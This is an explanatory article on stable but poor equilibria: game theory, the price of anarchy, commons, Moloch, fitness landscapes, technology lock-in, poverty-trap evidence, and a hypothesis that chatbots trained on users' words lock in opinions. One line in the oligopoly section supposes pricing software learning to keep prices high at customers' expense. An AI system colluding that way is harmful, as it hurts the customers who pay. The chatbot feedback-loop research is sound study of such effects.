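# Stable but Poor Equilibria: How Local Optimisation Gets Stuck, and Whether Advanced AI Could Make It Permanent

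## What a stable but poor equilibrium is

A stable but poor equilibrium is a state that no single member of a system has reason to leave, even though the members could reach a better one together. Countries that arm against one another and end up no safer are in such a state, and so are fishing fleets that empty the waters they depend on. Economists, game theorists and evolutionary biologists have studied the pattern, mostly under different names. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up because software that competes and optimises faster than people might make such states worse, help people escape them, or make one permanent.

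The simplest case involves only one searcher. Suppose seven positions in a row have the values 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 9 and 7, and a search keeps moving to the higher neighbouring value until no neighbour is higher than the current one. The search ends on the 5 if it starts from any of the first three positions, and on the 9 if it starts from any of the other four. The 5 is a local optimum, a state better than every state within one small step of it, though worse than a distant one. The first three positions are its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there. Local optima and their basins both depend on the length of the step. A search that could check positions up to three places away would move from the 5 to the 6, and then to the 9.

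With several agents, the small step is one agent changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by taking such a step. The mathematician John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided that players may choose at random between their options. An equilibrium can still be Pareto-inferior, which means that some available alternative is better for at least one agent and worse for none.

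### Two small games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does: 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect, and each gets 1 when each could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium and the only one of its four outcomes that is Pareto-inferior. Starting from mutual cooperation, each switch to defection gains the player who makes it one point but lowers the pair's total by one. The first player to switch goes from 2 to 3 while the total falls from 4 to 3, and the second goes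 from 0 to 1 while the total falls from 3 to 2.

The stag hunt has a different structure. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here there are two equilibria in which the hunters do not randomise: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. The second is Pareto-inferior to the first, but a hunter who expects the other to go after hare does best to do the same. (With these payoffs hare is also the safer choice for a hunter who has no idea what the other will do, which makes it the risk-dominant equilibrium.)

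Players who agree to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma still have a reason to break the agreement, but hunters who agree to hunt the stag have no reason to break theirs as long as each believes the other will keep it.

### Two meanings of "stable"

Under Nash's definition, a state is an equilibrium if nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Engineers and biologists usually call a state stable if the system returns to it after a disturbance. A state can meet one definition without meeting the other, and the stag hunt contains an example.

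Suppose a large population of hunters meets in random pairs, and a share *x* of them hunts stag. A stag hunter then earns 3*x* on average and a hare hunter earns 2, so the two choices earn the same when *x* is two thirds. The population is then in a Nash equilibrium, because no hunter gains by switching, but the equilibrium is unstable. If a few more hunters try stag, stag hunting earns more and others follow; if a few drop out, the population moves towards hare. When everybody hunts stag or everybody hunts hare, no hunter gains by switching and the population also recovers from small changes. The population moves towards all-hare from any share of stag hunters below two thirds, so the worse state has the larger basin of attraction. An all-hare population goes back to hare if a tenth of its hunters try stag, but moves to all-stag if seven tenths try it at once.

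Neither kind of stability protects a state if enough of its members change course together, which is why anyone can hope to leave a poor equilibrium at all.

### Three meanings of "poor"

An equilibrium is Pareto-inferior if another state would be better for some participants and worse for none, judged by their own preferences. This is the least demanding criticism of an equilibrium, because establishing it requires knowing only what the participants want.

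An equilibrium can also be poor because total welfare is lower than it could be. This standard counts more outcomes as poor than Pareto inferiority does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, when one player defects and the other cooperates, they get 3 and 0. Their total of 3 is less than the 4 they would get from mutual cooperation, but the outcome is not Pareto-inferior because any change would make the defector worse off. Calling it poor therefore requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss. The judgment also depends on whose welfare is counted. Two sellers in a price war may be in a prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is poor for them, but their customers benefit from the low prices, and total welfare may well be higher than if the sellers had cooperated.

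The remaining meaning of "poor" is moral. A coffee plantation might destroy the habitat of a rare bird while the plantation's owner, workers and customers are all content. A critic who thinks the bird matters in itself has to defend that standard, and cannot do so by pointing to what the participants want. This is hardest when the process being judged has also shaped people's preferences. In *Earth A Status Report*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines descendants so used to communicating by text that most of them lose interest in music, and he does not find the prospect terrible. Those descendants would not vote to bring music back. Someone who still calls their world worse needs to argue that present tastes should bind people who do not share them, and Hanson doubts that there is a good argument for tastes that specific.

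The remedy depends on the sense in which the equilibrium is poor. If all the participants prefer another state, they need a way to move together. If a change could raise the total but would make some participants worse off, the winners can offer to compensate them. If nobody inside feels a loss, a critic can only persuade the participants or force them to change.

### Measuring the loss

Computer scientists' standard measure of how poor an equilibrium can be is the price of anarchy. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines it as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum, the best result a central planner could impose. The paper's first version, from 1999, called it the "coordination ratio", and the present name dates from 2001. A companion measure, the price of stability, comes from *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair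 Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues). It compares the optimum with the best equilibrium, which is the best arrangement a planner could propose without any single participant defecting from it.

Both papers count costs, so the equilibrium goes on top of the fraction. With payoffs one turns the fraction over, and in either case a ratio of 1 means that nothing is lost. For the two games above, adding up the players' payoffs gives:

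| | Best total | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4/2 = 2 | 4/2 = 2 |
| **Stag hunt** | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6/6 = 1 |

The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter hunts stag with probability two thirds. It also yields 4 on average, so the ratios don't change.

An example from Anshelevich and colleagues shows how far the price of anarchy can exceed the price of stability. A hundred users need a connection between the same two points and split the cost of whatever link they share. One link costs 1 and the other costs 100. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1. Nobody gains by moving, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 100. The price of stability is 1, because everyone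 using the cheap link is also an equilibrium. But a single indifferent user trying the cheap link is enough to upset the bad equilibrium, because the next user can then join for one half, and the rest gain by following. If the expensive link cost 10 instead, the bad equilibrium would waste less but be harder to leave, because nine users would have to move before a tenth gained by joining them. A large price of anarchy therefore does not imply that an equilibrium is hard to leave.

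In another of their examples, even the best equilibrium is poor. Four users can share a route that costs 1.01 in total, or take private routes that cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Sharing is cheapest overall, but an equal share is slightly more than 0.25, so the user with the cheapest private route leaves. The remaining three now pay almost 0.34 each, so the user whose private route costs 1/3 leaves too. The last two then leave for the same reason. The four end up paying about 2.08 in total, roughly double the optimum, even though each move saved money for the user who made it.

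Moves of this kind must eventually stop. Anshelevich and colleagues show this with a quantity called a potential, which falls with each improving move by exactly the amount the user saves. Since there are only finitely many arrangements, the potential cannot fall forever, and when it stops falling, no user can improve alone. A Nash equilibrium in these games is therefore a local optimum of the potential rather than of the total cost, so moves that each lower one user's cost can still raise the total.

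Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, points out that bounds on these ratios are meaningful only if the participants reach an equilibrium, and in the cost-sharing games the number of moves needed can grow exponentially with the number of users. The ratios also depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't change either player's reasoning, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 24/22, or about 1.09. Costs in money or minutes of delay have a natural zero, but it is unclear where the zero should be for human welfare.

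### From the commons to Moloch

The best-known example of the problem is the pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968). The pasture is open to all, and each herdsman tries to keep as many cattle on it as possible, because he keeps the whole profit from an extra animal and bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing. Retellings often omit Hardin's point that this arrangement may work well enough for centuries, while war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can carry. Once peace and better health let those numbers grow, overgrazing ruins the pasture.

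*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) made the idea popular among people who think about AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and gave it to the force that seems to run a system that everyone in it dislikes. One of the essay's main examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste reduces the monthly profit of every farm, including itself, by $1. A filter that prevents this costs $300 a month. If all the farms filter, each earns $700. If one stops, it earns $999 and the others earn $699. If none filters, they all earn nothing. A farm that stops filtering saves $300 and loses $1 to its own waste, so it gains $299 whatever the others do. The lake is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players.

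Alexander describes fourteen such "multipolar traps", from arms races to cancer, and draws a general rule from them. When people compete for one thing, somebody finds a way to do better by sacrificing something else of value, and rivals must copy the sacrifice or disappear. Everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without what they sacrificed. Spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and deliberate coordination have slowed this process so far, but Alexander fears that technology will weaken most of these restraints.

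*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that the essay is too gloomy because people are not perfectly selfish and most real dilemmas repeat. It says that even 95 per cent selfishness, rather than 100, would change a good deal. That would not be enough in the lake example. A farmer who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents would count the $999 that a filter saves the other farms as about $50, which is less than the filter's net cost to that farmer of $299. The farmer would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents for the filter to be worthwhile. The point about repetition is stronger, since farmers who meet every month can respond to one who stops filtering.

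Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, applied similar thinking to institutions in the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Yudkowsky traces stuck systems to three causes: decision-makers do not benefit from deciding well, they cannot get trustworthy information from those who have it, or the system is in a Nash equilibrium that is worse than another. The book's main example is intravenous food for infants who cannot digest normally. American hospitals long used a formula based on soybean oil. Yudkowsky cites a trial of infants who already had liver damage, in which 12 of the 49 on soybean oil died and 6 needed a liver transplant, compared with 3 who died and 1 who needed a transplant among the 42 given fish oil.

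All three causes appear in Yudkowsky's account of why the formula persisted. Scientists who might have run a large, decisive study would have earned little credit for it, because prestigious journals prefer discoveries to replications. Anyone who knew about the harm had no way to make their warning more believable than the hundreds of others competing for public attention. The journals keep their prestige because hiring committees look to them, and the committees look to them because the best papers go there, so neither side can change course alone. Only this last cause is a poor equilibrium in the strict sense. An official who blocks a reform because they would lose from it may be preventing a large gain in total welfare, but the existing state need not be Pareto-inferior.

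Critics often object that the central point of both works is elementary game theory, and they are right. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou mention in passing, as already known, that Nash equilibria can fall short of the best overall result, and they give the prisoner's dilemma as the most familiar example. Hanson objects more sharply in *Earth A Status Report*. He had read Moloch as a name for competition in general, which he credits with most of what has gone right in the history of life. When readers told him that Alexander meant only that bad equilibria are bad, he answered that this is a mood and does not support Alexander's remedy of handing the world to a single AI with good values.

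Textbook game theory shows that poor equilibria can exist. Alexander's essay adds a prediction that competitors will keep finding new values to trade away as technology opens new opportunities. This prediction could be false, and some AI researchers reject a premise behind it because they think agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy (the strategy-stealing assumption). Yudkowsky is more practical and offers a way to ask why a particular institution does not improve and whether a better stable state exists. Alexander's use of a single name for all these cases makes the second question easy to miss. His essay groups military spending with hospitals whose record systems cannot exchange data. Hospitals that had adopted a common system would have good reason to keep it, but a country whose neighbours had disarmed could still gain by rearming.

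## How small improving steps and early leads hold a system in place

Hospitals with incompatible record systems, a species, a farming household or a market can all stay stuck even when no one's interests conflict. Sometimes this happens because every small change makes things worse, although a large one would make them better, and sometimes because one option got ahead early and its lead now makes it the best choice for each newcomer.

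### Peaks, valleys and ridges

The American geneticist Sewall Wright described the problem of small steps in 1932 with an image now called a fitness landscape. Every possible genotype (a complete set of gene variants) is a place on a map, and neighbouring places differ by one mutation. The height of a place is its fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring its carriers leave. Selection favours fitter genotypes, so it moves a population uphill until it reaches a local optimum, or peak.

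A landscape can have several peaks when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Suppose a bacterium has a fitness of 1, either of two mutations alone lowers it to 0.99, and both together raise it to 1.05. The double mutant would take over once established, but selection keeps removing the single mutants that could lead to it. A single birth could produce both mutations, but if each occurs in one birth in a million, both occur together in only one in a trillion. Each further mutation needed makes the combination another million times rarer.

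Populations do cross narrow valleys, in ways that depend on their size. In a small population, chance (known as drift) can outweigh weak selection. Among 100 bacteria, a new mutation that reduces fitness by 1 per cent has about 3 chances in 1,000 of spreading to all of them, compared with 10 in 1,000 for a harmless one. Among 1,000 bacteria, its chance is about 4 in 100 billion. Very large populations can cross another way. Among 10 million bacteria, about 2,000 carry one of the two mutations needed for the crossing at any time, even though selection keeps removing them. Roughly every 500 generations, one of their offspring also acquires the other mutation, and about one in ten of these double mutants survives and spreads. The crossing therefore takes roughly 2 million generations in the population of 100 and 5,000 in the population of 10 million, but 50 million in the population of 1,000,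 which is too large for drift and too small to produce double mutants often.

A changing environment can also help by temporarily removing a valley. If a drug or a new food source makes the single mutants fitter for a while, the population can cross before the valley returns. Wright himself proposed that if a species were divided into small, partly isolated groups, one group could drift across a valley, climb the higher peak and then spread, a process that involves selection between groups. Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli reviewed this theory in 1997 and found few observations that it explains better than ordinary selection does.

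The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets has argued that the image of hills and valleys is misleading because it has only two horizontal dimensions. In a genome with 1,000 sites and two variants at each, every genotype has 1,000 neighbours that differ from it at one site. If one genotype in 500 is viable and the viable ones are scattered at random, each has two viable neighbours on average. Viable genotypes form a network across the whole space once that average exceeds one, so even a landscape in which 99.8 per cent of genotypes are lethal has ridges running through it. A population that faces a valley in one direction can therefore often go round it.

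This works for populations that can drift along a level ridge, but it does not help a search that accepts only improvements. If the same genotypes have random fitness values instead of being simply alive or dead, each upward step leaves about half as many better neighbours as before, and the climb ends after fewer than ten steps on average. Real landscapes are smoother than that, since similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness. In 2023 Andrei Papkou and colleagues published the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of one gene in the bacterium *E. coli*, measured in the presence of an antibiotic. They found 514 peaks, but there were plenty of uphill paths to the highest ones, and which peak a population would climb depended heavily on chance. The experiment varied only a short stretch of one gene, but it suggests that the number of peaks is a poor guide to how often evolution gets badly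 stuck.

### When a lead feeds itself

In these examples, the height of a place does not depend on how many are already there, but a technology often becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Engineers improve a machine as they gain experience with it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of a track gauge, which becomes more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) modelled buyers who arrive one at a time and choose whichever technology gives them the best return at that moment.

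Suppose technology A is worth 10 + 0.1*n* to its next buyer and technology B is worth 8 + 0.2*n*, where *n* is the number of people who already use that technology. The first buyer compares 10 with 8 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 8 and does the same. After a hundred buyers, A is worth 20 to the next one, while B is still worth 8 because nobody has bought it.

How poor this outcome is depends on whether early users benefit from later improvements. Telephone users do, because each new subscriber is another person they can call. In that case, everyone would be better off with B once each user had more than 20 fellow users, so universal use of A is Pareto-inferior. Arthur instead assumed that each buyer keeps the version sold on the day of purchase. The first 20 buyers would then do worse under B than under A, the 21st would do equally well, and only later buyers would gain. B's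 total welfare overtakes A's with the 42nd buyer, and for 100 buyers it is 1,790 against A's 1,495. Even then, B would be better for everyone only if later buyers compensated the early ones.

The subsidy needed to correct the mistake grows as more people buy A. Before anyone has bought A, a subsidy of just over 11, spread across the first ten buyers, is enough to establish B. Once a hundred people have bought A, B needs 60 users before it can match A's payoff of 20, and the subsidy comes to 366. A small tax or subsidy that would have decided the outcome early has no effect later, which is what Arthur means by "locked in".

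With only one type of buyer, anyone who knows the payoffs can predict the winner. Arthur's main model has two types, who arrive in random order. Suppose one type values A at 2 points more than B, the other values B at 1 point more than A, and each existing user adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff for both types. At first each type buys its favourite, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with equal probability at each arrival. If A gets more than 10 users ahead, buyers who prefer B switch to A. If B gets more than 20 ahead, buyers who prefer A switch to B. From then on everyone buys the leader, and its lead only grows. A wins with a probability of about two thirds, and the winner is usually settled within a few hundred buyers. Someone who knew every preference and payoff could calculate those odds but could not say which technology would win. This is called path dependence because the result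 depends on early events, here the order in which buyers arrive, and not only on which option is best.

The result rests on several assumptions, and Arthur tests some of them. If returns eventually stop growing, both technologies may survive. If they diminish, as with hydroelectric dams once engineers have used up the good sites, the market splits in a predictable way. In the model, nobody owns either technology, so nobody has a reason to pay the first ten users of B. Buyers also do not look ahead. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version, adds that foresight can make lock-in worse, since buyers who expect A to win have another reason to choose it.

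### The QWERTY dispute

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that an alphabetical layout made his machine's typebars jam, so he rearranged the letters to make the bars for most words come up from different directions. Remington built about a thousand of these typewriters. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and rival manufacturers copied it. Arthur calls QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" for touch-typing and cites a report that August Dvorak's 1932 layout is 35 per cent faster.

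The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He attributed QWERTY's survival to the match between keyboards and typists' skills, the savings from a single system, and the cost of retraining. He also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retrained typists' gains in speed paid for the training within about ten days of full-time work.

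Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study badly designed and noted that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was then the Navy's expert on such studies. A 1956 experiment for the US government contradicted the Navy study. Its typists needed more than 25 days of practice, four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout, and then improved more slowly than colleagues who trained further on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that any advantage of the Dvorak layout was small at most. They also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten rival layouts in open competition, and that the owner of a much better standard has a strong reason to pay for its early adoption. Arthur's model excludes such payments.

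Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about keyboards. Switching a computer to the Dvorak layout now takes only a change in settings and some practice, but few people do it. Their criticism does not affect Arthur's mathematics, but it raises the standard of proof for any particular case. The survival of a standard is not evidence of lock-in, because the best standard would survive too. Someone who alleges lock-in has to show that the alternative is better by enough to justify the effort and expense of switching.

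When technologies improve with use, it is hard to tell whether the better one won, because the losing one never gets the improvements. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have beaten petrol cars with equal development, and cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam engine could match the weight and fuel cost of a conventional one. But the study compared an engine refined over seventy years with one that existed only as a design, and we can't observe how steam engines would have turned out with the same seventy years of development.

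### Poverty traps

For households, researchers can come closer to running history again, by giving some of them assets and watching what follows. A poverty trap is a state in which people remain poor because they are poor and not because of anything else about them. In the simplest model a household's productive assets next year are

*K*ₜ₊₁ = *sA f*(*K*ₜ) + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ

where *f* turns assets into income, *A* is how productive the household is, *s* is the share of income it saves, and *δ* is the share of its assets that wears out. If each additional asset earns less than the last, the household ends up at the same level wherever it starts. But if income jumps once the household owns enough to run a small business, there can be two stable levels with a threshold between them. A household below the threshold slides back, and one above it keeps growing. The household has a valley to cross,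 because it cannot buy a tenth of a cow.

*Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a threshold in rural Bangladesh. The charity BRAC gave very poor women training and assets worth about US$490, adjusted for local prices, and 91 per cent of them chose a cow. A random draw decided which areas received the programme in 2007 and which had to wait. The estimated threshold was US$504, slightly more than the price of a cow, and the transfer lifted about 66 per cent of recipients above it. Over the next four years, those households' assets grew by 16 per cent on average, while the other recipients' assets shrank by 14 per cent. Most of the households left below the threshold had owned nothing before, and they typically fell short by about US$16, roughly the price of a cart or a shed. After eleven years, the gap between the two groups in assets and consumption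 had widened.

Women who already owned a cart may have been better at business to begin with, since the random draw did not decide who owned one. Balboni and colleagues have two answers. First, in the areas that had to wait, households with slightly more assets did not pull ahead. Second, the threshold should be lower where cows earn more, so among women with identical starting assets, some were above their threshold and others below it. Those above it still did better. These results make the objection less likely to be right but do not rule it out, since talent for keeping cattle may show only once someone has a cow.

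An earlier review, Kraay and McKenzie's *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (2014), found that such traps are rare. Burundi, Haiti and Nicaragua, where incomes barely changed between 1960 and 2010, were exceptions. Among 110 countries, the poorest fifth grew by 2.2 per cent a year, slightly faster than the richest fifth. Kraay and McKenzie also doubted that many households stay poor because they lack a large sum of capital. Of 2,200 small firms in Sri Lankan cities, 23 per cent had started with US$500 or less. Small grants to tiny businesses in Sri Lanka, Mexico and Ghana earned average returns of between 5 and 20 per cent a month, which suggests that small investments can be worthwhile, although women's businesses often gained nothing. Where people can choose among many trades with different start-up costs, they can move up in small steps, so no large gap keeps them poor.

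Kraay and McKenzie made an exception for remote places with few ways to earn a living, such as the Ethiopian rangelands, where a herd below a certain size cannot migrate to better pasture. The Bangladeshi villages resemble those places, since poor women there worked as labourers or maids while richer women kept livestock. The two studies are therefore compatible, as long as we don't assume the Bangladeshi threshold applies everywhere.

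Later work gives more reason for caution. In *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026) applied the Bangladesh method to seven similar programmes in low-income countries and found no evidence of a threshold. Ed Jee (2025) did find evidence of traps after pooling 27 randomised programmes in 17 countries. Those programmes transferred more than $50 million to 75,000 households, according to Jee's summary for the World Bank. *Poverty Traps*, a review by Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, reports Jee's main estimate that 59 per cent of households were below their local threshold but only 25 per cent of all households were trapped, because many of the others could save their way across or would have ended up at the same level from any starting point. Three of the review's four authors also worked on the Bangladesh study. Jee's method can detect traps that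 an average over households would hide, but it requires more assumptions about how people save and produce.

The same review describes a survey of 7,500 rural Indian households over three decades that found no poverty trap. Upper-caste households tended towards a level of wealth three times that of disadvantaged castes, and temporary setbacks or windfalls did not change the level either group tended towards. A one-off gift would do little to reduce this kind of persistent poverty, because its cause is discrimination rather than a lack of assets.

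### When models learn from the people they advise

An opinion can also gain from an early lead if people become surer of it because others seem to share it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that AI chatbots can create a feedback loop of this kind. Developers train language models on what people write, the models repeat those views to their users, and the users' next messages become training data for later models.

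In the mathematical version, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI pools everyone's current estimates and broadcasts the result, which each person combines with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains everyone's earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become too confident, and pass the excess confidence back to the AI.

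Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each trip round the loop multiplies old confidence by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this product is below 1, old confidence fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a constant rate, so early errors outweigh everything the group measures afterwards. At 1.1, fifty trips multiply the original confidence by about 117. The group becomes ever more certain of a false number, and which one depends on accidents in the first few rounds, much as in Arthur's market.

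Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 users both weights need only exceed 0.1. That holds only if the weight the AI gives each person does not shrink as the number of users grows. An AI that averages its users gives each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1). The product then reduces to *λ*₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. They also list forces that the model leaves out, including fact-checking and the abilities that AI systems acquire from sources other than people.

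The team next ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority's only information was what those people had told it. They discussed four questions from a Reddit debating forum, including whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. On all four, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can operate in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about real people, because the same model played every part, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new facts entered the discussion.

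The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related they were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop is real, diversity should fall over time, and it should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. Over the long run, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The second prediction had stronger support. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three version changes with data. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures showed declines, but only two were statistically significant.

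Qiu and colleagues call these results preliminary and say that they do not know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same dates, and the data cover only three version changes. A narrower range of topics also does not show that people hold false beliefs that nobody can correct. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite the hypothesis when they warn that deploying AI could tip a society into a worse equilibrium, but they do not test it. A better test would randomly assign people to receive different chatbot answers and track their opinions over time. Companies with their own chatbots could do this most easily, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters the answers before users see them.

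## When each agent's best choice leaves everyone worse off

Social dilemmas, unlike the case of the household that cannot afford a cow, involve conflicting interests. Each agent's best choice leads to an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. The cause is an externality, an effect of a choice on people other than the one who makes it. A driver who joins a crowded road considers their own journey time but not the few seconds they add to the journey of everyone behind them. Every other driver does the same, so they all sit through delays that nobody took into account.

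### Why a commons gets worse as more people use it

Suppose *n* herdsmen share Hardin's pasture and each unit of grazing is worth 1 − *X*, where *X* is their total grazing. A herdsman who grazes *x* then earns *x*(1 − *X*). Grazing slightly more adds 1 − *X* to his earnings per extra unit, but it also lowers the value of the grazing he already does, which reduces his earnings by *x* per extra unit. He stops when the two are equal, at *x* = 1 − *X*. His extra grazing also reduces the other herdsmen's combined earnings by *X* − *x* per unit, which he ignores.

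All the herdsmen reason alike, so *X* = *nx*. Putting this into *x* = 1 − *X* gives *x* = 1/(*n* + 1) for each herdsman and *X* = *n*/(*n* + 1) for the group. Together they earn *X*(1 − *X*) = *n*/(*n* + 1)². A single owner would choose *X* = 1/2, which maximises *X*(1 − *X*), and earn 1/4. The herdsmen therefore earn a fraction 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the most the pasture could yield.

| Herdsmen | Total grazing | Total earnings | Share of the best total |
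|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.250 | 100% |
| **2** | 0.67 | 0.222 | 89% |
| **9** | 0.90 | 0.090 | 36% |
| **99** | 0.99 | 0.010 | 4% |

Two herdsmen would do best to agree on a quarter each, which earns each 0.125. But if one expects the other to keep to a quarter, his best choice is three eighths, which earns him 0.141 and cuts the other's earnings to 0.094. When neither holds back, each grazes a third and earns 0.111. They lose little, because each still bears half the damage he does. Among 99 herdsmen, each bears only about 1 per cent of the damage he does, so he has almost no reason to hold back. In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon described the extreme case, in which anyone may fish a sea and boats keep joining until fishing there yields no profit.

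The same formula describes *n* companies that each decide how much to sell when the price is 1 − *X*. Competition reduces their profits in the proportions shown in the table. Customers benefit from the lower prices, as in any price war, so if pricing software learns to keep prices high, the companies escape their dilemma at the customers' expense.

The formula assumes that the herdsmen care only about themselves, decide once, and cannot watch or punish one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities where these assumptions did not hold and shared pastures and fisheries lasted for generations.

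### Two roads and a shortcut

The economist Arthur Pigou used a pair of roads to make a similar point in 1920. In the modern textbook version, one road is wide and always takes 60 minutes. The other is shorter but narrow, and takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes driving.

If a share *f* of the drivers took the narrow road, the average journey would last 60 × (*f*² + 1 − *f*) minutes. This is lowest when *f* is one half. Half the drivers would then need 30 minutes and the rest 60, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3. The equilibrium is also Pareto-inferior, because under the better arrangement half the drivers would save 30 minutes and the others would lose nothing. But that arrangement would not last, because anyone on the wide road could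 halve their journey by switching to the narrow one.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for a road network of any size if delays rise in a straight line with traffic. The pasture has no such limit because herdsmen can keep adding animals, while the number of drivers is fixed. The ratio can be higher when delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road's journey time rises with the fourth power of traffic, as in a formula traffic engineers often use, the ratio for the two roads is about 2.15.

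The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make everyone's journey longer. Suppose there are two routes, each with one narrow road and one wide road like Pigou's. Drivers split evenly and take 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. The city then opens a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads, one after the other. Since a narrow road never takes longer than a wide one, everyone takes the shortcut, and the journey takes 60 + 60 = 120 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route alone, although closing the shortcut would save everyone half an hour.

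### Racing by millionths of a second

In some dilemmas, agents spend money only to get ahead of one another. Suppose two trading firms compete for a prize of 10, and a faster connection costs 3. If neither buys it, each wins half the time and earns 5 on average. If one buys it, that firm earns 7 and the other gets nothing. If both buy it, each again wins half the time but earns only 2 on average. Each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does.

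Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) described a real race of this kind in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, a fund that tracks the same index in New York becomes more valuable too, but for a few milliseconds some traders there still offer it at the old price. The fastest firm buys it from them. Between 2005 and 2011 the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the typical profit on each hardly changed. Competition had raised the speed needed to win without reducing the profit available. They estimated that profit at about $75 million a year for this one pair of investments. They also reported that a company had spent some $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip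 from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Ordinary market records do not show the losers of a race, so it is hard to tell from them how often firms race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or to cancel an offer. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data covered 2.2 billion messages about FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. For the hundred largest companies, a race took place about once a minute in each company's shares, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

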